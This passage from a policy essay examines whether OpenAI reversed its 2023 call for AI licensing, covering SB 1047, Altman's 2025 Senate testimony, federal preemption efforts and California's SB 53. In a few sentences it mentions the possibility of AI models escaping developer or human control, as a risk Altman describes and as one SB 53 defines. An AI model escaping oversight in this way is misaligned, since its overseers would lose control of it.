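Kwon mainly argued that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the defence and intelligence agencies were better placed than California's attorney general to handle a bill meant to prevent attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, since such a bill is partly a national security law. He added that experts in the field were scarce, and that if states competed with the federal government to hire them, each would have too few.

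This is a serious point, but it would have been stronger against a Californian licensing agency, which would have needed staff able to judge every new model. SB 1047 needed fewer such staff because developers would test their own models and hire their own auditors. The bill also required the state to keep its guidance and audit rules consistent with those of the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI), one of the bodies Kwon wanted in charge.

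Kwon also warned of a "patchwork of state laws". He thought a single federal framework would help the United States stay ahead of China and lead the development of global standards. He compared AI with the telephone and the internet, which he described as mainly federal matters. Wiener was promoting SB 1047 as the first law of its kind in the country, so the patchwork was still a forecast, though New York and Illinois later passed frontier AI laws. The forecast was reasonable, but it isn't a reason to think California's rules would be bad.

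The argument that drew the most attention was that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. To support it, Kwon quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, who had warned of "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in California. In a letter to Wiener published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Lofgren said she rarely gave the legislature her views on its bills.

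Incorporating elsewhere would have achieved little. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener called the claim that companies would do so a "tired argument", because the bill would still apply to companies that served Californians from other states. A company could have stayed outside the bill's scope by refusing Californian customers, as Lofgren suggested, but it would have lost a very large market to avoid an audit and some paperwork. Her warning makes more sense if companies feared having to pay damages, which Kwon did not mention.

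Kwon thought the states could still make rules on bias in hiring and on deepfakes, and help build data centres and power plants.

### The replies from Wiener and two former employees

Wiener replied the same day that the letter did not criticise "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. That is slightly too strong, because Kwon objected to putting the attorney general and the new board in charge. But in the letter Kwon did not argue that the threshold was wrong, the audits too frequent or the penalties too high, and he did not ask for any amendment or say what changes would win OpenAI's support. OpenAI may have raised such points with Wiener's staff in private.

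A day later, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, wrote to Governor Newsom and the legislature's leaders. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024), they said they were "disappointed but not surprised" and that the company's complaints did not seem to be in good faith. They pointed out that OpenAI had already promised the White House, and governments meeting in Seoul, to do most of what SB 1047 required. The bill would mainly have made companies prove that they were keeping those promises.

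They also answered OpenAI's argument that the bill would drive companies out of California. They wrote that OpenAI had given a similar warning about the European Union's AI Act, and that companies had not left. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes to the bill and then judged it probably beneficial.

Saunders and Kokotajlo were hostile to OpenAI. They had left because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely, and they objected that they had been made to choose between giving up their right to criticise it and risking valuable shares. The bill's whistleblower protections would have helped people in their position. Their claim that OpenAI knew federal efforts were no substitute is a guess about what its leaders believed, but anyone can check their comparison of the voluntary promises with the bill.

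Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that opposing the bill was in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". He said the plan was for OpenAI and others in the industry to study the long-term risks, agree on voluntary commitments for what to do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, and offer the results as a template for legislation. SB 1047 looks a lot like the last step of that plan. If he remembers it correctly, some people at OpenAI expected binding rules of this kind before Altman spoke to the Senate. But the plan may have been shared only among Kokotajlo's colleagues, and never adopted by OpenAI's executives.

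### Was there a federal alternative?

OpenAI's best defence is that Altman had asked for a federal agency and never promised to support state regulation. Some members of Congress also opposed the bill. Eight had urged Newsom to veto it, Fortune reported, and Nancy Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

The defence would be more persuasive if Congress had been considering a law of similar force. In June 2024, Senator Mitt Romney told Roll Call (2024) that the United States had taken no regulatory action to restrict uses of AI that could threaten human existence. That April, he and three other senators had proposed a framework for federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks*, 2024). Their proposal broadly resembled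 Altman's agency, but it was a letter to fellow senators. It did not become a bill until December, after Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 (Office of Senator Angus King, *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act”*, 2024).

The closest Congress had to a binding bill was S. 3312, sponsored by Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, considered it the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI introduced in Congress so far. But in *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024), the institute criticized the bill for leaving out advanced general-purpose models, the kind OpenAI makes, and for letting companies certify their own compliance.

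S. 3312 imposed its main safety duties on organisations that deployed "critical-impact" systems, for example to run a power grid or to help make decisions in criminal justice. The later version published by the U.S. Congress kept that focus on use. The bill was stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because it required these organisations to assess a system's risks at least 30 days before making the system public. But a company did not take on this duty merely by training a frontier model. The bill was no replacement for SB 1047, and Kwon did not mention it.

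Kwon named three bills that OpenAI did support. Anna Makanju, its vice-president of global affairs, had announced the endorsements that summer, as McKay reported in *OpenAI Backs Three Key Senate AI Bills*. The most relevant was the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have given the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Under a substitute text prepared for the committee, the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024*, the institute would have helped companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" and assessed AI systems using information that was public or that companies chose to provide. Companies could have volunteered their models for a government testing programme, but the sections on testing would not have forced them to disclose anything. The text also ruled out any new enforcement powers for the institute's parent agency.

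The other two bills had even less to do with restraining OpenAI. The CREATE AI Act would have built a shared computing resource for researchers, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would have funded scholarships and fellowships, according to *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the committee's votes on 31 July. None of the three bills would have regulated a frontier model, although Kwon introduced the endorsements as examples from "a series of bills to regulate frontier AI models".

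He also cited President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The order required developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety-test results to the federal government, though Kwon described it in terms of voluntary commitments. This reporting duty was much weaker than SB 1047's, and it was already at risk because the Republican platform for the November election pledged to repeal the order, as DLA Piper noted three weeks before Kwon's letter. At the committee meeting in July, Senator Ted Cruz had also tried to remove the provision establishing the AI Safety Institute from the bill that OpenAI endorsed.

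Under one section of SB 1047, the Act would not apply wherever federal law preempted it, so California's rules could have filled the gap until Congress acted. Saunders and Kokotajlo made this argument in their letter. A supporter of federal licensing might still have opposed the bill, for instance because a state law could make Congress feel less need to act, but Kwon gave no reason of this kind.

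### The claim that the bill was a capture scheme

Some opponents repeated the charge of regulatory capture, this time against an actual bill, claiming that the large AI companies were behind SB 1047. Investors and start-up founders were prominent in the campaign against the bill. A partner at AllegisCyber Capital, the co-founder of LegislatureAI and staff of free-market think tanks signed an *Open Letter* asking for a veto.

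Part of the opposition was to an earlier draft. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* objected that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could misuse their models. No company can honestly promise that, and the burden would have been worst for companies with the fewest lawyers. The final bill instead required developers to take reasonable care.

The $100 million threshold also weakens the charge. Few start-ups spend that much on computing power for one model, and those that do can afford an auditor. A large company trying to keep out competitors would have had little reason to ask for that threshold or for several of the bill's other provisions. The bill would have reserved a seat on the Board of Frontier Models for the open-source community and barred board members from having a financial interest in regulated companies. It also included plans for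 CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for start-ups, though the legislature would still have had to fund it.

The charge is more plausible for companies that publish their models for others to download and modify. The bill required developers to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies of their models did not cause critical harm. A company like OpenAI, which offers its leading models through its own service, can monitor how customers use them and cut off dangerous users, but a company can't take back a model it has published. The final bill therefore limited its shutdown rule to copies under the developer's control, though the duty of care still applied to the rest. Ng had worried about open-source developers in 2023, and Goldman named him among the critics of such laws.

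Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, not the companies that stood to gain from it. Supporters pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Meta, three of the largest AI developers, all opposed it, although xAI was in favour. This is good evidence that the big companies had not arranged the bill for their own benefit. It is weaker evidence about the bill's likely effects, since a law can protect companies from competition even if they oppose it.

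### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he objected to using cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

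This was an odd reason for a veto, since hardly anyone had been asking California to regulate small models, and many of the bill's opponents had wanted assurances that it would not affect them. But Newsom's wish to judge actual risk resembles Altman's preference for a threshold based on capabilities. Kwon's letter to Wiener did not ask for such a threshold, although the request would have been consistent with what Altman had said in 2023.

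Newsom vetoed the bill, as OpenAI wanted, but he rejected the company's main argument. He disagreed that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress failed to act. Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations in his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*.

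### Was it a reversal?

Whether OpenAI reversed its position depends on how strict the bill was compared with what Altman had proposed, which level of government would regulate, and why OpenAI opposed the bill. On strictness, the case for a reversal is good, because the bill was milder than Altman's spoken proposal in most respects, although it provided for damages. The case is weaker when the bill is compared with his written request, which would have allowed registration alone, but that request also included testing before release.

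On the level of government, the case fails. Kwon's argument about national security fits a request for a federal agency.

Kwon's other reasons are harder to reconcile with Altman's 2023 call for a federal licensing agency. If audits and a safety protocol would slow innovation and put America's lead at risk, a licensing agency would surely have done so too, and nationwide. Kwon did not identify anything that had changed since Altman's request.

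So opposing SB 1047 was not a clear reversal, and critics who treat it as one give too little weight to the difference between state and federal regulation. But OpenAI could easily have shown that the level of government was its real objection by endorsing the framework from Romney and his colleagues in Kwon's letter. The framework was four months old when Kwon wrote, dealt with the same weapons risks and would have put the federal government in charge.

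## Altman's 2025 testimony against government approval of AI models

Kwon's letter against SB 1047 left open whether OpenAI still wanted the federal licensing agency that Altman had proposed in 2023. In April 2025, Altman told a conference audience that the agency was no longer quite the right idea, and in May he told the Senate Commerce Committee that a government approval process for AI would be "disastrous".

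### The exchange with Cruz

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, raised the subject on 8 May 2025 at a hearing on competition with China. According to the transcript in Lima-Strong's *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* (Tech Policy Press, 2025), Cruz warned that "standards" is often a code word for regulation, and that European standards for the internet had killed Europe's technology industry. He complained that American states were copying the EU, and likened SB 1047 to a vehicle-registration office for AI models. He then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI".

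"I think that would be disastrous," Altman replied.

The question was leading, since few witnesses would defend a process that Cruz, the chairman, had already called heavy-handed and European. His examples were also wrong. SB 1047 would have let developers release models without approval, and the EU's AI Act does not require a public authority to approve each general-purpose model, the kind behind ChatGPT. Developers must document these models and publish a summary of each model's training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act does require a check before release for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but in most cases the provider does the check itself.

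Altman did not correct any of this. Most of his explanation had little to do with approval. He said that AI depends on computing power, algorithms and data, and that America could fall behind if it had uncompetitive rules on training data or could not make chips at home. Only his last point was relevant to Cruz's question. He said that if rules stopped American companies from offering the products people want, customers would turn to someone else's. He also said he was nervous about standards set too early, though he did not mind a government body adopting standards the industry had already worked out.

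According to the summary above the transcript, Altman called it disastrous to require developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out". That would be a far more extreme position than opposing government approval, because a company can test its own models without any official having the power to block them. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, a post in his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this summary and asks whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its systems. Altman told Senator John Hickenlooper the same day that outside testers were a critical part of OpenAI's process. But Cruz's example, SB 1047, did require developers to test their models, and Altman did not distinguish that duty from government approval.

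### His other answers that day

In May 2025, Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that housed the US AI Safety Institute, to set standards. She wanted a yes or no. The other three said yes. Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." His answer was less supportive than OpenAI's position the previous summer, when it had endorsed Cantwell's bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act. He sounded unenthusiastic even about voluntary federal standards, which could not have blocked a model.

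Senator Amy Klobuchar asked whether regulation should be based on risk, and Altman agreed. This committed him to very little, because the EU's AI Act is also based on risk, as was the threshold he had proposed for licences in 2023.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he knew of nobody on the committee proposing European-style pre-approval, and asked Altman whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said it was not, and that "some policy is good", but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works" he had become more afraid that policy would go too far. He compared AI to air travel, where passengers trust a plane without testing it themselves. The comparison weakens his case against pre-approval, because part of the reason passengers trust planes is that the Federal Aviation Administration must certify an airliner's design before it can carry them.

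Altman made his most concrete complaint when Senator Eric Schmitt asked him what had gone wrong in Europe. He said OpenAI staff had an in-joke about announcing a great new feature that was "not available in the EU", because a model had to go through a long process there first. He did not name the law responsible. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so they could not have required those delays. Senator Cynthia Lummis blamed the EU's data protection law for limiting access to the best models. Altman's example was a real case of regulation slowing a product down, but it did not involve a licensing agency for dangerous AI.

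### Altman's 2023 and 2025 positions compared

| Subject | May 2023 | 8 May 2025 | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government permission | An agency that grants licences and can withdraw them | Prior approval would be "disastrous" | Direct |
| Safety standards | The government should create them | Industry should work them out, and government may then adopt them | Direct |
| Tests before release | Tests that a model has to pass | Outside testing as part of OpenAI's own process | Partial |
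| Need for regulation | Government intervention "will be critical" | "Some policy is good" | Mostly emphasis |
| Level of government | Federal | One "light touch" federal framework | Little |
| China | A reason not to slow American industry too much | The same reason, now central | None |

The words in the table about government intervention come from Altman's 2023 testimony, as O'Brien reported it. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*, an item in a legal news digest, calls the change a "striking reversal" and notes that a licensing agency had been Altman's "number one" recommendation. He was counting off a list, so the number may show only that he put the idea first, not how much he valued it.

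In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) told the committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) during President Trump's time in office. In 2023 he had not known how long it would take, and had wanted licences only for very powerful models, on the approach to AGI. By his own account, then, the period for which he had wanted licensing was now less than four years away or had already begun. This weakens the defence that Cruz had asked him about approval for AI in general, not just for very powerful models. In the statement, Altman also acknowledged that AGI would create new risks and said OpenAI tested its models relentlessly for that reason, but he made no proposal for regulating them.

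### Altman's reason for changing his mind

Chris Anderson, the head of the TED conference, had asked Altman about licensing four weeks earlier, on 11 April, in a question that wasn't loaded against it. He called Altman one of the most eloquent proponents of safety and asked whether he still believed in a licensing agency. In The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI's Sam Altman on the Future of AI*, Altman replies that the agency is not "quite the right policy proposal" because he now knows more about how government works.

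Altman's answer to Anderson at TED is better evidence that he changed his mind than his answer to Cruz. Anderson described Altman's own proposal rather than a European caricature of it, and most of his questions reflected worry about the dangers of AI. If Altman had only been telling audiences what they wanted to hear, he would have had reason to defend the agency to Anderson, but he dropped it again, in gentler words.

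Altman's explanation is still thin, because he did not say what he had learned or which part of government he had learned it from. Someone could reasonably give up on licensing after concluding that officials were too slow to judge new models, or that an agency would fall under political control. Without such detail, nobody can check whether Altman learned his lesson before he changed his position or found it afterwards to justify the change.

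Altman still believed AI was dangerous. He told Anderson that people could misuse very powerful models for bioterrorism or cyberattacks, and that models able to improve themselves might escape human control. He no longer supported giving the government the power to refuse approval, but he still wanted outside safety testing for very advanced models, perhaps under a framework that the companies themselves put together. He did not say whether the testing should be compulsory. He has been fairly consistent about testing. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reports that OpenAI let the Trump administration review its Astra model under a voluntary scheme, and that Altman expected such work with governments to become more important.

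### Microsoft's change of position

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman at the 2025 hearing. In 2023, Microsoft had backed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that run them. When Cruz asked the other witnesses about prior approval, Smith agreed with Altman and said "we have to be very careful not to have these pre-approval requirements", because they would slow innovation. He did not mention Microsoft's earlier support for licensing or explain the change.

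Smith was more open to a government role than Altman was. He said yes to Cantwell's question about NIST, and told another senator that the United States could not influence other countries' rules if it did nothing itself. At the end of the hearing he suggested that the federal government should lead on "product safety and pre-release reviews". Supporting these reviews was consistent with opposing pre-approval, since a review before release need not include a veto. But Microsoft's 2023 proposal had gone well beyond reviews.

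Microsoft's priorities had also changed. In his prepared statement, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), Smith asked Congress to support innovation, the spread of AI through the economy, and exports. Microsoft was spending more than $80 billion that year on infrastructure, and he wanted faster federal permits for such projects, telling the senators that one wetlands permit alone took 18 to 24 months. A company with that complaint has an obvious reason to be less keen on a new licence for data centres, even though wetlands permits have nothing to do with AI safety.

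### Politics, China and business

Washington's attitude to AI regulation changed greatly between the two hearings. In 2023 Altman spoke to a Judiciary subcommittee that wanted to know how to restrain AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025) gave the purpose of the second hearing as examining how "removing regulatory barriers" could help the United States dominate the industry. President Trump had by then reversed much of his predecessor's AI policy. In his opening statement, Cruz attacked even measures that sounded voluntary, such as official guidance on best practice, and said many in the industry had "foolishly" supported them. Altman spoke soon afterwards, put aside his script and said Cruz had inspired him.

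Altman also wanted quick permits, more electricity and clear rules on training data. OpenAI was building Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that he had announced with Trump in January. Disagreeing with the chairman about licensing could have lost OpenAI goodwill it needed for these requests.

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster whom Mowshowitz quotes, said the discussion had shifted from reining AI in under President Biden to building it out, and that Altman had shifted with it. Wildeford's best guess is that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. Mowshowitz is harsher. He describes a pivot to "jingoism and opposing all meaningful regulation", and thinks Altman's phrase "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" amounts to no regulation at all.

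Gary Marcus, who testified beside Altman in 2023, doubts that Altman meant what he said then. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) calls him "phenomenal at reading the room" and writes that he believed him at the time but probably shouldn't have. Marcus's best evidence is OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels, since that concerns what the company wanted in 2023. The contrast with Altman's 2025 testimony is weaker evidence, because Altman could have been sincere in 2023 and later lost his nerve or changed his mind.

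The political explanation is probably right about Altman's change in tone. Within a month, he went from mild doubts about a licensing agency to calling government approval of AI models "disastrous". The main difference was the audience, and asking for a licence in front of Cruz would have lost him trust. The explanation also makes his 2023 testimony look worse. If he adjusted his views to suit Cruz, he may also have adjusted them to suit the worried senators of 2023, when asking for a licence earned trust.

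Competition with China is a weaker explanation for Altman's change of position. He told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", but he had asked for licensing in 2023 despite the same rivalry. The most obvious change since then was the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, which Altman called "not a huge deal" when Cruz asked how important it was.

The commercial explanation has more support. By the second hearing, ChatGPT had over 500 million weekly users, so delaying a model had become much more costly. Altman told Schmitt that American companies could build a lead by winning customers early and using what they learned to improve their products. He admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning that the argument suited his company. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S.*, reports that nearly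 a fifth of OpenAI's staff now worked in sales, while half of those who had studied the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by the previous summer. OpenAI therefore had more to lose from an approval process, but this doesn't show why Altman changed his mind. He could have learned something discouraging about government in the same two years.

### A clearer reversal than SB 1047

OpenAI could say it opposed SB 1047 because a state was doing a federal job. Altman could not use that defence in May 2025, because Cruz asked what would happen if the whole country adopted prior approval. The regime Cruz described was no stricter than the licensing Altman had requested in 2023. Altman's reasons for opposing it, speed and competition with China, applied equally to a licensing agency in 2023.

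Altman's testimony was a reversal, and a clearer one than the opposition to the California bill. Cruz's question was loaded, so the exchange alone would leave some doubt, but at TED Altman had already withdrawn his support for the agency. He stopped supporting a requirement for government approval, not all regulation, so Marcus overstates the case when he writes that Altman tried to block regulation at every turn.

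The testimony is weaker evidence than Kwon's letter of how OpenAI would respond to a real law, though. Congress was not considering a licensing bill, and Schatz knew of no one on the committee who wanted one, so Altman lost nothing by opposing the idea and could have gained little by defending it. With Kwon's letter, in August 2024, OpenAI had tried to stop a bill that passed the Assembly a week later.

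## Federal preemption of state AI laws: deregulation or another form of capture?

When Altman testified in May 2025, Congress was not considering a licensing bill, but state legislatures had hundreds of AI bills before them. Eight weeks earlier, OpenAI had asked the Trump administration to help shield AI companies from those bills. In 2023, critics had accused AI leaders of wanting heavy rules that would burden smaller rivals, but OpenAI now wanted lighter rules for itself and other AI companies.

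### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

On 13 March, OpenAI responded to the White House's request for suggestions for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025) put preemption first among the company's proposals. He suggested a voluntary partnership in which companies would give the federal government access to their models and share what they had learned about them. In return, they would get relief from the 781 state AI bills he had counted so far that year.

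The Commerce Department would run the scheme, perhaps through a "reimagined" US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI). Companies could test models at secure federal sites and receive classified intelligence about threats such as Chinese espionage. They would also get easier access to government contracts and strong protection for any information they shared. The government would coordinate technical standards for guarding frontier models against national security risks.

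Lehane's central request, near the end of the proposal, was for participating companies to receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". He gave SB 1047 as an example. No state had yet enacted a frontier safety law, so OpenAI was asking for protection from laws that states might pass later.

It is hard to tell how much state law OpenAI wanted to override. The 781 bills covered AI of every kind, but the specific request concerned only frontier model security. The narrower reading fits better with Kwon's 2024 letter, which left deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states. But "liability protections" could mean more than preemption of AI statutes, because people can also sue a company under ordinary negligence law. Lehane did not say whether he wanted to limit those suits.

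The proposal is clearer about what companies would owe in return. OpenAI was offering very loose oversight in place of binding state law. Companies would take part on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", and Lehane proposed no minimum that they had to share, no penalty for leaving and no consequence if a test showed that a model was dangerous. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025) accurately describes the bargain as relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary access to models.

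Lehane's main argument was competition with China. He wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they could hold back only the American side. This is a fair point about a model like DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, but it would have applied equally to the federal licence that Altman had requested.

Lehane gave a second reason in an interview with Axios, saying that companies like OpenAI had "gotten pretty comfortable" with how they were releasing AI responsibly. He thought the biggest risk might now be missing out on the opportunity. This change of belief about danger gives some support to the changed-circumstances reading, but he pointed to no test or discovery behind it. He also said OpenAI's policy work was "intersecting with where the administration is going", which suggests that the company was adjusting to the government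 as well as to the evidence. In the same interview he compared AI to electricity, which fits poorly with seeking lighter state rules because American states regulate electric utilities closely.

### Google's request and the missing federal framework

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), filed the same day, asked the administration to support preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. Google wanted "a unified national framework" focused on national security, but did not describe the framework's rules. It generally advised regulating particular uses of AI through existing laws for each sector, and intervening directly only where "demonstrably necessary". Unlike OpenAI, it did not offer testing in exchange for preemption. Google had opposed a "Department of AI" in 2023, so its request did not reverse its earlier position.

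Even Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, criticized OpenAI's preemption proposal, though he had often written about the danger of too much state regulation. He told Nguyen (2025), in *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?*, that the proposal "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen explains that OpenAI had not offered a national framework to replace what the states were working on.

Ball supported preemption and was not hostile to OpenAI. After helping to shape the Trump administration's early AI policy, he published *Be It Enacted* in Hyperdimensional, proposing a federal framework that would override state rules. In June 2026 he said he was joining OpenAI to work on its frontier policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

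The testing partnership that OpenAI could cite as a replacement for state law relied on a body with no secure legal basis. The bill to establish that body in law, which OpenAI had endorsed in 2024, had failed, and Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. If Congress had granted OpenAI's request as written, it would have removed the states' power to bind frontier labs without creating a federal power to replace it.

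### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a much broader measure to the president's tax and spending bill. The measure would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Senators then tied the ban to federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, concluded that either version would have blocked most AI laws in any state it applied to. Congress would have set no national AI rules to replace the blocked laws.

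The moratorium was a top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Microsoft had called for powerful models to be licensed two years before.

OpenAI's position was vaguer, and most of the evidence for it comes from Altman's appearance before Cruz's committee. When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" for the states, Altman said he was unsure what that meant, but that a single light-touch federal approach sounded great. He also told Cruz he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of rules. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* cites that remark in describing how technology leaders welcomed the idea.

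Altman's answers do not quite endorse the moratorium, since a single federal approach would still be a form of regulation and the moratorium provided none. But he did not ask Cruz to put federal safety rules in place first. *In 10 years, all bets are off* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, by contrast, called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* quotes Cantwell, who sponsored the amendment with the Republican Marsha Blackburn, as saying the Senate could not "just run over good state consumer protection laws". The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Cruz himself voted to remove the measure after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed, and he promised to bring it back.

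Supporters tried again that winter, seeking to attach preemption to the annual defence bill. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported that some conservative House Republicans saw it as federal overreach, and that a separate bill would probably not get the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Companies seeking preemption therefore had to win over some Republicans as well as Democrats, which made a deal that included real federal rules more likely than a ban on state AI laws alone.

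### OpenAI's letter to California and the passage of SB 53

Six weeks after the Senate vote, OpenAI tried to get a similar result from California itself. The legislature was considering SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047. On 11 August, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to treat a frontier developer as meeting the state's requirements if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

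When OpenAI (2025) published the letter, it warned that a patchwork of state rules "could slow innovation without improving safety". It asked readers to imagine the space race if state-by-state regulation had held up the development of transistors.

The newsletter writer nomadsvagabonds, in *The Safe Harbor Trap*, objects that this would have replaced California's standards rather than harmonised them with others. If complying with another framework automatically counted as complying with California's, the state could no longer enforce its own standards. The writer also doubts that the appeal to federal standards was sincere, since Congress had not passed any.

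The objection is stronger for the federal route than for the European one. The EU's code contains substantial commitments on safety and security, and the European Commission can enforce the law behind it. An agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and a company can end it. OpenAI already worked with CAISI, so it could have met California's requirements without doing anything new. It was also surprising that OpenAI suggested the European option, because in March Lehane had complained that some state bills copied the EU.

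Still, the letter was more constructive than Kwon's a year earlier. In it, OpenAI identified a form of state law it could accept, though one that would have required very little of the company.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its heaviest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Examples include a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control.

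A developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on the model. It must tell California's emergency services office about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report serious dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers.

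SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It mainly requires companies to disclose their safety practices and keep the promises they publish. It does not require independent audits or a way to shut a model down, and it does not ban the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk.

OpenAI got part of what it wanted. California may accept federal incident-reporting standards in place of its own if they are at least roughly as strict. OpenAI welcomed this as a path towards harmonisation with the federal government. But the provision covers only incident reports, and a voluntary testing agreement would not satisfy it. The legislature also accepted the argument against a patchwork within the state, and barred cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

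Politico reported that Lehane later counted California as an early success for his state-by-state strategy. In 2026, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53. But the preemption Lehane had requested in March 2025 would probably have overridden that law, because it is a state regulation focused on frontier model security.

### Executive action and the Leading the Future super PAC

On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court, for example by arguing that they unconstitutionally burden trade between states. A president cannot cancel state laws by executive order, though Birhane and colleagues describe this one as banning state AI regulation. OpenAI had acknowledged this limit in a footnote to its March submission, writing that preemption "will require an act of Congress". Just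 before Trump signed the order, National Law Review suggested that the footnote might undermine the legal case for the order.

In 2026 the White House published a four-page framework asking Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and to set a light national standard. A commentary on it, *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, welcomes the recognition that Congress must actually pass a law and cannot just attach a ban on state rules to a few child-safety measures. Just Security, a legal journal, is more critical, noting that "undue burden" has no settled meaning in preemption law, so courts would have to decide which state laws survived. OpenAI's blueprint that June also included preemption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* found that the blueprint specified preemption in far more detail than the testing methods meant to accompany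 it.

By then the dispute had also reached election campaigns. Leading the Future, a super PAC, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The group wants a single national approach to AI. The first candidate it targeted was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act.

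Brockman's donations are his own and do not establish what OpenAI wants. OpenAI wrote in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that AI developers should be clear about their policy positions and how they advocate for them. It is fair to hold the company to that standard by examining its own letters, submissions and endorsements. The donations do show that one of OpenAI's most senior leaders was willing to spend heavily to oppose the kind of state law that the company had asked the federal government to override.

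Andreessen argued in 2023 that AI executives wanted the government to protect them from start-ups. Two years later, his firm and OpenAI's president were paying for the same campaign against state regulation, an alliance that also fits poorly with his theory.

### The case against fifty sets of rules

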